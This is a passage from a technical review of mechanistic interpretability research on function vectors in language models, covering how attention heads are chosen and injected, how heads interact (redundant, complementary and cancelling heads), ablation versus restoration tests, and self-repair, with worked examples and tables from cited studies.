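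Adler and colleagues made 72 paired comparisons of in-place and summed injection in Gemma-2-2B, covering six tasks, three splits of the word pairs, two ways of choosing heads (by AIE and by departure from typical output) and two ways of building the vectors. In-place injection averaged 57.0% accuracy and summed injection 44.2%. The table shows the results for the AIE heads, using either their average outputs or the differences from their typical outputs.

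| Task | Average outputs, summed | Average outputs, in place | Differences, summed | Differences, in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Capital | 91% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Past tense | 47% | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| Country's language | 27% | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 53% | 38% | 76% |
| English to French | 0% | 3% | 10% | 24% |

In-place injection did much better than the summed differences for currencies, no better for capitals, and worse for countries' languages. Adler and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call in-place injection "uniformly stronger".

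Early delivery doesn't seem to be the main reason that summing does worse here. If it were, the loss should be greater for heads further from the injection layer. The AIE heads are much further from it than the heads chosen by departure, yet the loss from summing was almost the same for the two groups, 12.5 and 13.0 points.

Some of the damage may also come from adding the heads' typical outputs, which have little to do with the task, to a single layer. In the table, subtracting these outputs cuts the AIE heads' average loss from about 17 points to about 8. However, subtraction slightly lowered the accuracy of summed vectors built from the other group of heads, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

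The injection method may also help explain why GPT-J's ten heads did so much better on past tenses for Adler and colleagues than in the original work. Adler and colleagues injected the heads' outputs in place at twice their natural strength, and past tense was the task on which in-place injection did better in the original GPT-J comparison. The prompts also differed, so the injection method may not explain the whole gap.

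The largest reported gap is from Park and colleagues, whose method reached 90.0% with Llama 3.1 8B on 57 tasks, compared with 33.2% for a standard function vector. This gap is harder to interpret because their method changes which heads contribute, how strongly each contributes and where the outputs enter, which means the result doesn't isolate the effect of in-place injection.

The cleaner comparisons favour in-place injection as a default, with a gain that ranges from nothing in GPT-J to about 16 points.

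### Choosing the layer and the scale

Summed injection requires choosing a layer, and a poor choice can make a good set of heads look useless. Todd and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they added the vector after about the first two thirds of the model's layers. In Llama 2 70B, the drop came after layer 48 of 80. The layer mattered less in GPT-J when the answer was already in the prompt, as when the task is to pick the fruit from a list of words.

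A third of the depth is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it isn't always best. For visual relations, Fu and colleagues found the highest accuracy around layer 19, with weaker effects in earlier and later layers. In-place injection doesn't require choosing a layer, but it can't be used to find where in the model a vector stops working, so summed injection is still useful for that.

The best scale varies even more between models. Wang and colleagues tried scales up to 25 or 30 in Gemma-2 models, but only up to 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Their single-prompt vectors are sums without the averaging:

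$$v(p) = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in A} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They added each vector to prompts without examples at a range of layers and scales, and took the highest accuracy as its score:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\max}(v) = \max_{m,\,\alpha} \mathrm{Acc}^{(m,\alpha)}(v)$$

This is a sensible way to compare vectors from different prompts, because a fixed scale would penalise a short vector even if it pointed in a good direction. But the maximum over many settings is partly raised by chance, and it measures a vector's best-case performance, so these scores aren't directly comparable with results at one fixed layer and a scale of 1.

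*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a similar search over eight scales from 0.5 to 5 and further values around the best one. Its vectors are differences between the average residual stream with and without examples, not sums of head outputs, so its results are not direct evidence about how to choose heads.

A poorly chosen scale could also make well-chosen heads look ineffective. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 models without examples, even after a search for the best layer. One possible reason is that the scale was too small. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues used a scale of 10 for in-place injection, and Wang and colleagues searched even higher scales. A negative result at a scale of 1 would be weak evidence that the chosen heads don't carry the task.

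For answers longer than one token, experimenters must also decide how long to keep intervening. When Todd and colleagues had models continue ordinary sentences, they added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. Park and colleagues intervene only once, at the end of the prompt. The model stores the altered results, so it can still use them when generating later tokens.

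### The choice of heads still matters

In-place injection determines where each head's output goes, but the heads still have to be chosen. In Gemma-2-2B, when average outputs were injected in place, the AIE heads kept their large lead on capitals, scoring 90% against 20% for the heads chosen by departure. On countries' languages, the heads chosen by departure led 53% to 27%.

Pham and colleagues likewise found that changing how they ranked heads could raise accuracy by up to 19.4 points, slightly more than the largest gain from changing the injection method. Park and colleagues took the outputs of randomly chosen heads from runs with ten examples and substituted them into runs without any. Accuracy depended heavily on which heads they picked.

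In-place injection still differs from the AIE test in one way. The test restores a single head while the others keep their usual outputs, but the intervention changes ten or twenty heads at once.

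## Why the best single heads may not form the best set

If the heads' effects add together, the ten best single heads are also the best set of ten. Otherwise, the best set can leave out even the head that scores highest on its own.

### Set value and interaction

Take any set of heads *S*. In a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, the experimenter restores all the heads in *S* at once, each at its own position, and records how much some measure of success *M* rises. The set value is the average rise over prompts and tasks:

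$$v(S) = \operatorname{mean}_{\tilde p}\left[ M(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t} \text{ for every } h \in S) - M(\tilde p) \right]$$

Restoring nothing changes nothing, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. If *M* is the probability of the correct answer, the set value of a single head is its AIE. The interaction between heads *i* and *j* is the difference between what they do together and the sum of what they do separately:

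$$I(i,j) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j)$$

Three heads can also interact in a way that no pair of them shows, for instance if a later layer responds only when all three outputs are present. In general,

$$v(S) = \sum_{i} v(i) + \sum_{i<j} I(i,j) + \text{terms for three or more heads}$$

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, break up a model's output in a similar way. They point out that anyone who doesn't measure the interactions is assuming they are zero.

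If all the interactions are zero, the *k* heads with the highest single scores form a best set of size *k*. Suppose a set of *k* heads includes a head *j* from outside the top *k*, and so leaves out a head *i* from the top *k*. Replacing *j* with *i* changes the set's value by $v(i) - v(j)$, which can't be negative. Repeating such replacements turns the set into the top *k* without lowering its value, so no other set of that size is better.

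Small interactions do limited damage. If the sum of single scores is off by at most ε for every set of size *k*, then the top *k* heads, *T*, fall short of the best set, *S\**, by at most 2ε:

$$v(T) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in T} v(i) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S^*} v(i) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v(S^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

But ε here is the error for a whole set, and ten heads form 45 pairs. If every pair interacted by only 0.01 in the same direction, the error would be 0.45, nearly as large as the sum of the ten best scores in GPT-J.

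### A four-head example

Suppose a model has four relevant heads, A, B, C, and D. Restoring one head at a time raises the correct answer's probability by 0.20 for A, 0.18 for B, and 0.02 each for C and D. The experimenter wants the best pair.

| Pair | Sum of single gains | Gain together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| A and C | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
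| B and C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.04 | 0.40 | +0.36 |

Ranking heads by their individual gains selects A and B. From those gains we would expect a joint gain of 0.38, but the actual joint gain is only 0.21, the fourth highest among the six pairs.

A greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, does slightly better. It starts with A. Adding B would then contribute 0.01, while adding C or D would contribute 0.02, so it picks one of those and reaches 0.22. This avoids B, which duplicates A. But the search still misses the best pair, C and D, which is worth 0.40, because each contributes little without the other.

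If there are no further interactions among three or four heads, the greedy search recovers at the next step. Adding D to A and C gives 0.60, while adding B gives 0.23. Ranking would take C or D as its third head and stay at 0.23. In a real model, though, a greedy search chooses from hundreds of heads at each step and may stop long before it happens to pick C.

Researchers used both procedures on attention heads before anyone had described function vectors. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) selected sets of heads in GPT-2 small by their individual effects and by greedy search, to see which heads carry gender bias. Changing the attention weights of ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

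### Redundant heads

Heads A and B behave like two heads that supply the same information. Once one of them has told the later layers that the answer should be an opposite, the other has little to add. The outputs themselves still add in the residual stream, so the ceiling must come from a nonlinear step further up. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a minimal example, using the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

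$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The experimenters built a tiny one-layer transformer in which two heads fed an OR gate, and tried three automatic methods for finding the components that matter. None of the methods identified both heads.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if either rock had been removed, so testing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. Mueller suggests that cases in practice are milder, because when several components push a network towards the same output, each usually adds something measurable. At the time, Mueller knew of no demonstration of fully redundant, simultaneously active components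 in a large language model.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for OR-like connections in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must name the correct one of two people. The components feeding such a connection almost always had the same function. Adler and colleagues found interchangeable sets of ten heads in GPT-J. This could also be a sign of redundancy, but the sets might perform equally well just because their heads have similar separate effects.

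Backup heads do little while another head is working and take over when that head fails. A backup head's average output comes from working prompts, where the main head is active, so it probably captures little of what the backup head can do. Restoring that average would make the backup head look unimportant, even though it could perform the task if the main head failed.

### Complementary heads

Heads C and D have almost no effect alone but a large effect together. A minimal example of this kind of interaction is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which acts as an AND gate on binary inputs because it is 1 only if both are 1.

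A task might ask for a word's opposite in French, so that the answer to "wet" is "sec". One head might carry the information that the answer is an opposite, and another that it is in French. Restoring only one of them would make "dry" or "mouillé" more likely but would hardly change the probability of "sec". This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that AND-like connections typically join components with different functions.

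Complementary heads are hard to identify because irrelevant heads also score near zero. Opiełka and colleagues report that AIE scores cluster around zero, with a long tail of higher values, and conclude that only a few heads have a measurable causal effect. This holds for heads tested alone, but some of the heads near zero might still matter in combination with others.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw something similar with feed-forward blocks. Restoring several neighbouring blocks together typically had a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that the blocks may jointly do something that none can do alone, or that restoring a whole run of layers stops corrupted information from passing between them. The second explanation would make the joint effect larger than the sum even if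 the blocks had unrelated functions.

### Heads that cancel one another

Some heads suppress the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three small Pythia models on prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers, from which the model has to work out the labelling rule. Among the heads whose outputs depended on the labels, Wang found "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the rules.

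Two heads can oppose each other without interacting. If a writer head adds 0.10, a canceller head subtracts 0.06, and together they add 0.04, their effects are additive. Ranking heads by their individual scores correctly puts the canceller at the bottom. In Wang's experiments, the effects of removing the writers and removing the cancellers were nearly additive on a logarithmic scale.

A canceller and a writer interact when the canceller's output depends on the writer's. One known type of head suppresses words from the prompt that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. In a shuffled-label prompt, where little promotes the correct answer, such a head may have nothing to suppress. After the experimenter restores several writers, it could start to counteract them. Fixing its output at an average might then help, because the output would no longer depend on the writers, even though restoring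 the head alone had no effect.

MacLeod and colleagues mention a more extreme form of dependence, the XOR function, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the effects of two heads combined this way, each head would appear useful when tested alone, but using both together would give no benefit.

Cancellation also makes it harder to use one list of heads for all tasks. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that suppressed the correct label on one of the rule tasks supported the correct answer on antonyms. Averaging such heads' scores over tasks can give a result near zero, even though the heads matter for each task.

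Training can produce heads that duplicate or oppose each other. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simple three-head model. The model's training objective depends only on the sum of the heads' contributions to each feature, so it determines the best total but not how the heads divide it. For example, a total of 1.0 could come from two heads contributing 0.5 each, or from one contributing 1.3 and another −0.3. Both versions perform identically until someone removes a head. Large models are more complicated, but they also sum their heads' outputs, so training probably leaves the division among heads open in some form there too.

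### An earlier head feeding a later one

A head in layer 12 receives a residual stream that contains the output of a head in layer 9. Suppose that restoring the layer-9 head changes where the layer-12 head attends, and that this raises the correct answer's probability by 0.10. Restoring the layer-12 head directly also raises it by 0.10. Restoring both raises it by only 0.10, because fixing the later head's output prevents the earlier head from acting through it. The interaction is −0.10, the same as it would be for two redundant heads, although these two perform successive steps of one process.

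The size of this interaction depends on the injection method. If the experimenter adds the averages to the stream without replacing the heads' own outputs, the later head can still respond to the earlier one, and the stream then receives both that response and the later head's average.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which two components are also complementary because one feeds the other. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that needs both words. The corrupted prompt replaces these words with random ones. Restoring only the head's original output has no effect on the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back the answer, because that output was computed when both words were present. Restoring a component therefore also restores the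 effects of the earlier components that fed into it in the original run. A ranking of single heads can then give the last head in a chain the credit for the whole chain.

### Interactions created by the probability scale

Heads can seem to cooperate when their effects are measured in probabilities, even if nothing in the model links them. A model's last layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct answer has probability $p$, adding 1 to its logit while leaving the others unchanged adds exactly 1 to its log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

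Start at a probability of 0.05, which is a log-odds of −2.94, and let each restored head add 1 to the log-odds:

| Heads restored | Log-odds | Probability | Gain from the last head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.050 | |
| 1 | −1.94 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 2 | −0.94 | 0.280 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.514 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.742 | 0.228 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.887 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 3.06 | 0.955 | 0.069 |

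One head raises the probability by 0.075. Five heads together raise it by 0.84, more than twice the 0.38 that their single gains add up to, even though their effects simply add on the log-odds scale. From a starting probability of 0.74, the same heads would seem redundant, because each further head would raise the probability less than the one before. So if the ten GPT-J heads raised the probability by more than the sum of their AIEs, that alone wouldn't show that they work together.

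On a single prompt this distortion doesn't affect the ranking, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. It can matter when the experimenter averages over prompts with different starting probabilities. Suppose a test has two prompts, an easy one that starts at 0.50 and a hard one that starts at 0.01. Each "easy" head adds 1 to the log-odds on the easy prompt only, and each "hard" head adds 2 on the hard prompt only. Alone, an easy head has an average gain of 0.12 and a hard head 0.03, so an experimenter who chooses the four top-ranked heads gets four easy ones. Together they gain 0.24 on average, less than half the 0.51 from the best set, which has one easy head and three hard heads. This happens even though all the effects are additive in log-odds. Adler and colleagues found that starting probabilities do differ between tasks in Gemma-2-2B.

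Measuring probabilities can also miss cancellers, because a probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads in GPT-2 small that are known to work against the correct name in sentences about two people. After they corrupted the prompt, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. With a stronger corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. They detected both heads in each case when they instead measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names.

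Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit differences over probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit differences most. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts, and that most effects of patching are roughly additive in logits. Accuracy can be even more misleading, since all the credit goes to whichever head happens to push the correct answer into first place.

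Logit differences can mislead too, because a change that only damages the model can lower the incorrect answer's logit and so look like an improvement. They also require a particular incorrect answer, and a prompt with ten shuffled answers doesn't obviously provide one. Using the log-odds of the correct answer against all other tokens avoids that choice, but these log-odds also rise when a head promotes every plausible answer equally.

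The right scale depends on the question. An experimenter who wants the highest average probability should compare sets by average probability, and interactions between heads on that scale matter for that goal. Log-odds or logit differences are better for finding out whether the heads themselves work together.

### What restoring or removing one head misses

Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to show that restoring one input at a time can miss inputs that removal would detect, and vice versa. With an AND gate, restoring one input to a corrupted run does nothing because the other is still missing, while removing either input from a working run breaks the result. With an OR gate, restoring either input is enough to recover the result, but removing one does nothing because the other remains.

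| | Restoring one head | Removing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant heads | Every one of them scores high | Every one of them scores near zero |
| Complementary heads | Every one of them scores near zero | Every one of them scores high |
| Heads with additive effects | Each scores its own contribution | Each scores its own contribution |

The four-head example shows the same reversal. Assume again that only pairs interact, and that restoring all four heads is as good as a working prompt. All four together then gain 0.61. The loss from removing one head is the difference between 0.61 and the value of the remaining three:

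| Head | Gain when restored alone | Loss when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Removal picks C and D, the best pair in this case, but it isn't a better method in general. If A and B were worth 0.50 each and 0.51 together, removing either would lower the score by only 0.01. Removal would still choose C and D, worth 0.40 together, even though A alone would be worth 0.50.

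Each test finds connections that the other misses, so running both helps. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only removal finds it, part of an OR gate if only restoration finds it, and additive if both do. Mueller also recommends combining the two tests. The classification depends on the cut-offs, however. If the experimenter keeps many more connections from one test than from the other, additive connections end up in the wrong class, so Chen and colleagues keep about the same number from each. Their combined method found more complete sets of connections than removal alone, but the sets reproduced the model's behaviour no better.

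Even together, the two tests can miss every head that matters. Suppose the model can perform a task with heads A and B, or with heads C and D. Restoring any one of the four has no effect because its partner is missing, and removing any one has no effect because the other pair still works. All four heads would score zero on both tests, and only an experiment that changed at least two heads at once could find them.

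### Correlated outputs and interacting effects

Two heads can have correlated outputs without interacting. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer on every antonym prompt and do nothing on other prompts. Their outputs are perfectly correlated, but their effects add exactly, so scoring them one at a time ranks both correctly. Conversely, two heads whose outputs vary independently across prompts can interact strongly if a later component responds only when both are active.

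The phrase "correlated effects" can blur this distinction. Mueller uses it for neurons that do different things but have similar effects on some prompts. In the example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. Removing one of the first two has little effect only if the other alone brings the third close to its maximum. If the third neuron added their inputs without such a limit, removing either one would have a visible effect, however closely the two were correlated.

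MacLeod and colleagues define an average interaction that combines both ideas. For a function *f* of two inputs, it is

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\, f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_X \mathbb{E}_Y\, f(x,y)$$

The first term averages over pairs of inputs as they occur together, and the second over pairs drawn independently. For $f = x + y$, the difference between the terms is zero however correlated the inputs are. For $f = xy$, it is the covariance of the inputs, so it is zero when they are uncorrelated, even though a product is not additive. The interaction $I(i,j)$ doesn't depend on correlation in this way, because the experimenter chooses which heads to restore and can test each one with and without the other. If two heads produce similar outputs on the same prompts, that is therefore a reason to check whether they are redundant, but not evidence that they are.

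### The case for single scores

Ranking heads one at a time takes much less computation than a greedy search. To choose ten heads in GPT-J, a greedy search would have to test 448 heads at the first step, 447 at the second and so on, or 4,435 sets in all. On 450 shuffled-label prompts, that is about two million runs, ten times as many as ranking takes, and the search could still miss pairs like C and D. A classical theorem guarantees that a greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if adding a head never lowers the value and each head's contribution can only shrink as the set grows. Complementary heads violate the second condition, and in the four-head example the greedy pair reaches only 55%.

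Single scores are also easier to reproduce. Chen and colleagues extracted circuits (sets of connections between components) from GPT-2 small with 30 different random seeds. Circuits based on gradient estimates of single effects varied much less between runs than those from greedy search or from learned masks, which train an on-off switch for every connection. But the more consistent circuits weren't necessarily more accurate. By their analysis, the gradient estimates were stable partly because they missed OR gates when used to estimate the effects of removing connections, while the other methods tended to find one input of each OR gate more or less at random.

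Every measured set value contains some error, so a search that compares thousands of sets on the same prompts will tend to pick sets that scored well partly by chance. The experimenter then needs fresh prompts to find out how good the chosen set is. Ranking 448 single heads has the same problem to a smaller degree.

The main argument for scoring heads one at a time is that it works well when the heads' effects nearly add, and there are reasons to think they often do, at least in logits. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gives mixed evidence from a related problem, replacing heads' attention patterns with fixed ones. It compared two rules for choosing a quarter of a model's 144 heads. The rule that better predicted how much replacing a single head would disturb the model also chose a set that disturbed the model less when replaced together. However, a small disturbance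 from replacing single heads did not reliably predict the result after 2,500 more training updates. Interactions between heads could explain that, but so could the way the model adapted during training.

GPT-J has 448 heads, which gives 2⁴⁴⁸ possible sets, or about 7 × 10¹³⁴, too many to test them all. Measuring only pairs is feasible, but it misses interactions among three or more heads, and finding the best ten heads from a complete table of pairs is still a hard optimisation problem. Mueller concludes that searching over sets may be necessary to find redundant components, and suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise.

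In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) used random sampling to search the 2⁵¹² possible sets of heads in an image model. They object that the methods behind function vectors and task vectors both evaluate single interventions, "ignoring emergent second-order effects". The objection applies more clearly to function vectors, since a task vector already contains the combined result of every head in the layers below. Todd and colleagues test their ten heads together, but only after choosing them one at a time, so a pair like C and D would never reach that test.

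## How much heads interact when it is measured

When experimenters remove several heads at once, the combined damage is sometimes close to the sum of the separate effects and sometimes nearly five times that sum. Only two of the studies examine function-vector heads. The others examine heads involved in choosing the right name in a sentence, copying repeated text, agreeing with a user, or finding a fact in a long document. These other studies show how strongly attention heads can interact, but they don't measure how often function-vector heads do so.

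### Comparing a joint effect with a sum

All of these studies test groups of heads by removing them. The experimenter removes each head alone, adds up the damage, and compares the total with the damage from removing the whole group. If the two differ, the heads interact, but the difference has the opposite sign from the one restoration would show.

In the four-head example, removing A from the full set lowers the score by 0.03 and removing B lowers it by 0.01, because each compensates for the loss of the other. Removing both lowers it by 0.21, far more than the sum. Removing either C or D lowers the score by 0.38, but removing both lowers it by only 0.40, because the pair already fails when one of them is missing.

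| | Removed together | Restored together |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant heads | More damage than the sum | Less gain than the sum |
| Complementary heads | Less damage than the sum | More gain than the sum |

If the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects, the heads may not interact, or interactions of opposite sign may cancel. Suppose C and D gained 0.21 together instead of 0.40. Their interaction would then be +0.17, while that of A and B would still be −0.17. Restoring all four heads would gain 0.42, the sum of the four single gains, and the loss from removing all four would equal the sum of the four single losses. An experimenter who tested only the whole group would conclude that the heads act independently, although both pairs interact strongly. Testing every subset would avoid this mistake but is practical only for small groups.

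### Writers and cancellers

The most direct evidence about function vectors comes from Wang's study of "writers" and "cancellers" in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts label pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 with A or B. In the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," a pair gets an A if its sum is above 7, so the last answer is A. Wang tested each model on two families of rules, which gives six settings. "Hierarchical" rules compare the numbers with a threshold or with each other, and "modular" rules depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

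The measure is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label, in nats. A rise of 0.29 nats multiplies the odds of the correct label over the wrong one by about 1.34.

Wang assigned the roles in two steps. He first calculated, on 192 prompts, how far each head's output pointed towards the correct label in the model's final layer, and how much of this depended on the example labels. This left 20 to 30 candidates per setting. He then took 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and copied each candidate's output from one prompt into the other, letting it affect the answer only directly. He counted a head as a writer if it recovered at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts, and as a canceller if it moved the answer at least 5% the wrong way. Across the six settings, he found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had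 a role in both rule families.

After fixing the roles, Wang tested them on 500 new prompts per setting by zeroing the outputs of the writers, the cancellers, or both groups. The last column gives the same difference when he replaced the outputs with their task averages instead of zeros.

| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum | Both removed | Joint minus sum | Joint minus sum, using averages |
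|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

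In the first setting, removing all 14 heads left the average answer unchanged, so a test of the whole group would have suggested that none of them mattered. The exact zero was partly luck, because five other random samples of prompts gave joint effects between −0.05 and −0.07. But the two groups opposed each other strongly, and with zero removal their joint effect was never more than 0.09 nats from the sum.

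With averages, however, the joint effect was below the sum of the separate effects in five of the six settings. The gap was as large as 0.17 nats, more than a third of the effect of removing the writers in that setting. Removing the cancellers therefore helped less once the writers were gone. This would be expected if some cancellers respond to what the writers add, and 23 of the 27 cancellers do have a writer in an earlier layer. The finding that the two groups barely interact thus depends somewhat on how the experimenter removes them.

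The result also depends on measuring effects in log-probabilities. When measured in accuracy, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 1.4 to 8.8 percentage points. For the 410M model on modular rules, removing both groups lowered the average log-odds by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%.

Comparing two groups of heads can only detect interactions between the groups, so the result would look the same even if the eight writers in the first setting all duplicated one another. The models could also barely do the tasks, with accuracies of 55% to 61% where guessing gives 50%. Heads might interact differently in a model that had learned the rules well.

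Wang didn't choose the candidates by AIE, and he notes that running both procedures under the same conditions would show how far they overlap. An AIE ranking should put most cancellers near the bottom, but a ranking by the absolute size of the effect can put them near the top. When Wang ranked heads by absolute size on the hierarchical rules, the top 20 in each model contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and only one of the 27 writers.

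Removing cancellers can help on one task and hurt on another, so a function vector should not always leave them out. On country capitals, removing the 410M model's cancellers raised the correct answer's logit by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on which rules defined the group. On antonyms, removing the group defined by the hierarchical rules lowered it by 1.56.

### Removing a whole list of function-vector heads

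Yin and Steinhardt tested the lists by removing heads in groups. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting from the top of a list ranked by each head's individual restoration score.

A list of heads could do well in such a test just because it suits the tasks that produced it. To guard against this, Yin and Steinhardt randomly split 37 tasks into 26 for scoring heads and 11 for testing the removals. They added eight new tasks to the test set, four of which were variations on the old ones, and used 100 prompts for each of the 19 test tasks.

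The comparison with induction heads needed another precaution because function-vector and induction scores are correlated. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. But the top function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, so removing many induction heads also removes function-vector heads. In the first version of the experiment, the damage from the two kinds of removal converged as more heads were removed.

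Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, only the removal of function-vector heads now did clearly more damage than random removal. The gap in damage between the two kinds of head grew with model size.

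Removing the listed heads had a substantial effect, so heads outside the list can't fully replace them, and scoring heads one at a time does produce a useful list. But Yin and Steinhardt didn't compare the damage from removing the group with the sum of the heads' individual effects, so their result doesn't measure interaction. Removing heads that duplicate one another would also do damage if all the duplicates were on the list, because the experiment removes them together. A function vector built from such a list would contain several versions of the same contribution.

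### Self-repair and backup heads

The worry that other heads might take over comes from research on a different behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Heads called name movers copy the correct name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, backup name movers became active, and "negative" name movers, which normally suppress the name, suppressed it less.

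Two later papers studied this compensation, known as self-repair, more generally. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported it at the level of whole layers in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed it to two causes, neither of which requires a spare head to take over. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one output makes the others count for more. The other is a small number of neurons that normally erase part of the answer and do so less once the head is removed.

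Backup heads are hard to find by testing heads one at a time. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ranked components by how much more damage their removal does once a primary set of heads is already missing. If *L(S)* is the damage from removing a set *S*, and *M* is the primary set, this growth for head *h* is

$$g(h) = \big[L(M \cup \{h\}) - L(M)\big] - L(\{h\})$$

which is the interaction between *h* and *M*, measured by removal. On the task of choosing the right name, this ranking recovered the backup heads that earlier work had documented. Gong and colleagues also show that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

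Missing the backup heads is a serious failure when the goal is to explain how a model works. It matters less when building a function vector, because a backup head mostly repeats what the primary heads already supply.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that removal causes the compensation. It argues that the opposing heads are already coupled to the main heads in the intact model and act as counterweights. Suppose a main head adds 1.0 to the correct answer's logit and a later counterweight always subtracts 0.3 times whatever the main head adds. The net effect is 0.7, and the separate and joint removals give:

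| Removed | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Main head | −0.7 |
| Counterweight | +0.3 |
| Both | −0.7 |

Removing the main head causes a drop of 0.7 instead of 1.0, so the model appears to repair 30% of the damage, even though the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. The separate changes add up to −0.4, which is 0.3 above the joint change. This difference has the same sign as in Wang's results with averages, but other mechanisms could also produce it. If an experimenter restored only the main head, the later counterweight would also respond and lower that head's score, with larger reductions for heads with stronger counterweights.

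### Induction heads and the heads around them

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Zhe Wang, 2026, not the author of the work on writers and cancellers) reports the largest interaction. Wang used a model's weights to estimate how well each later head can read what each earlier head writes, and sorted the heads into groups with many strong connections. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads.

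To test this group, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the second block only by copying from the first, so its improvement from the first block to the second measures its ability to copy. He then replaced heads' outputs with their averages and recorded how much of this improvement disappeared.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying ability lost |
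|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

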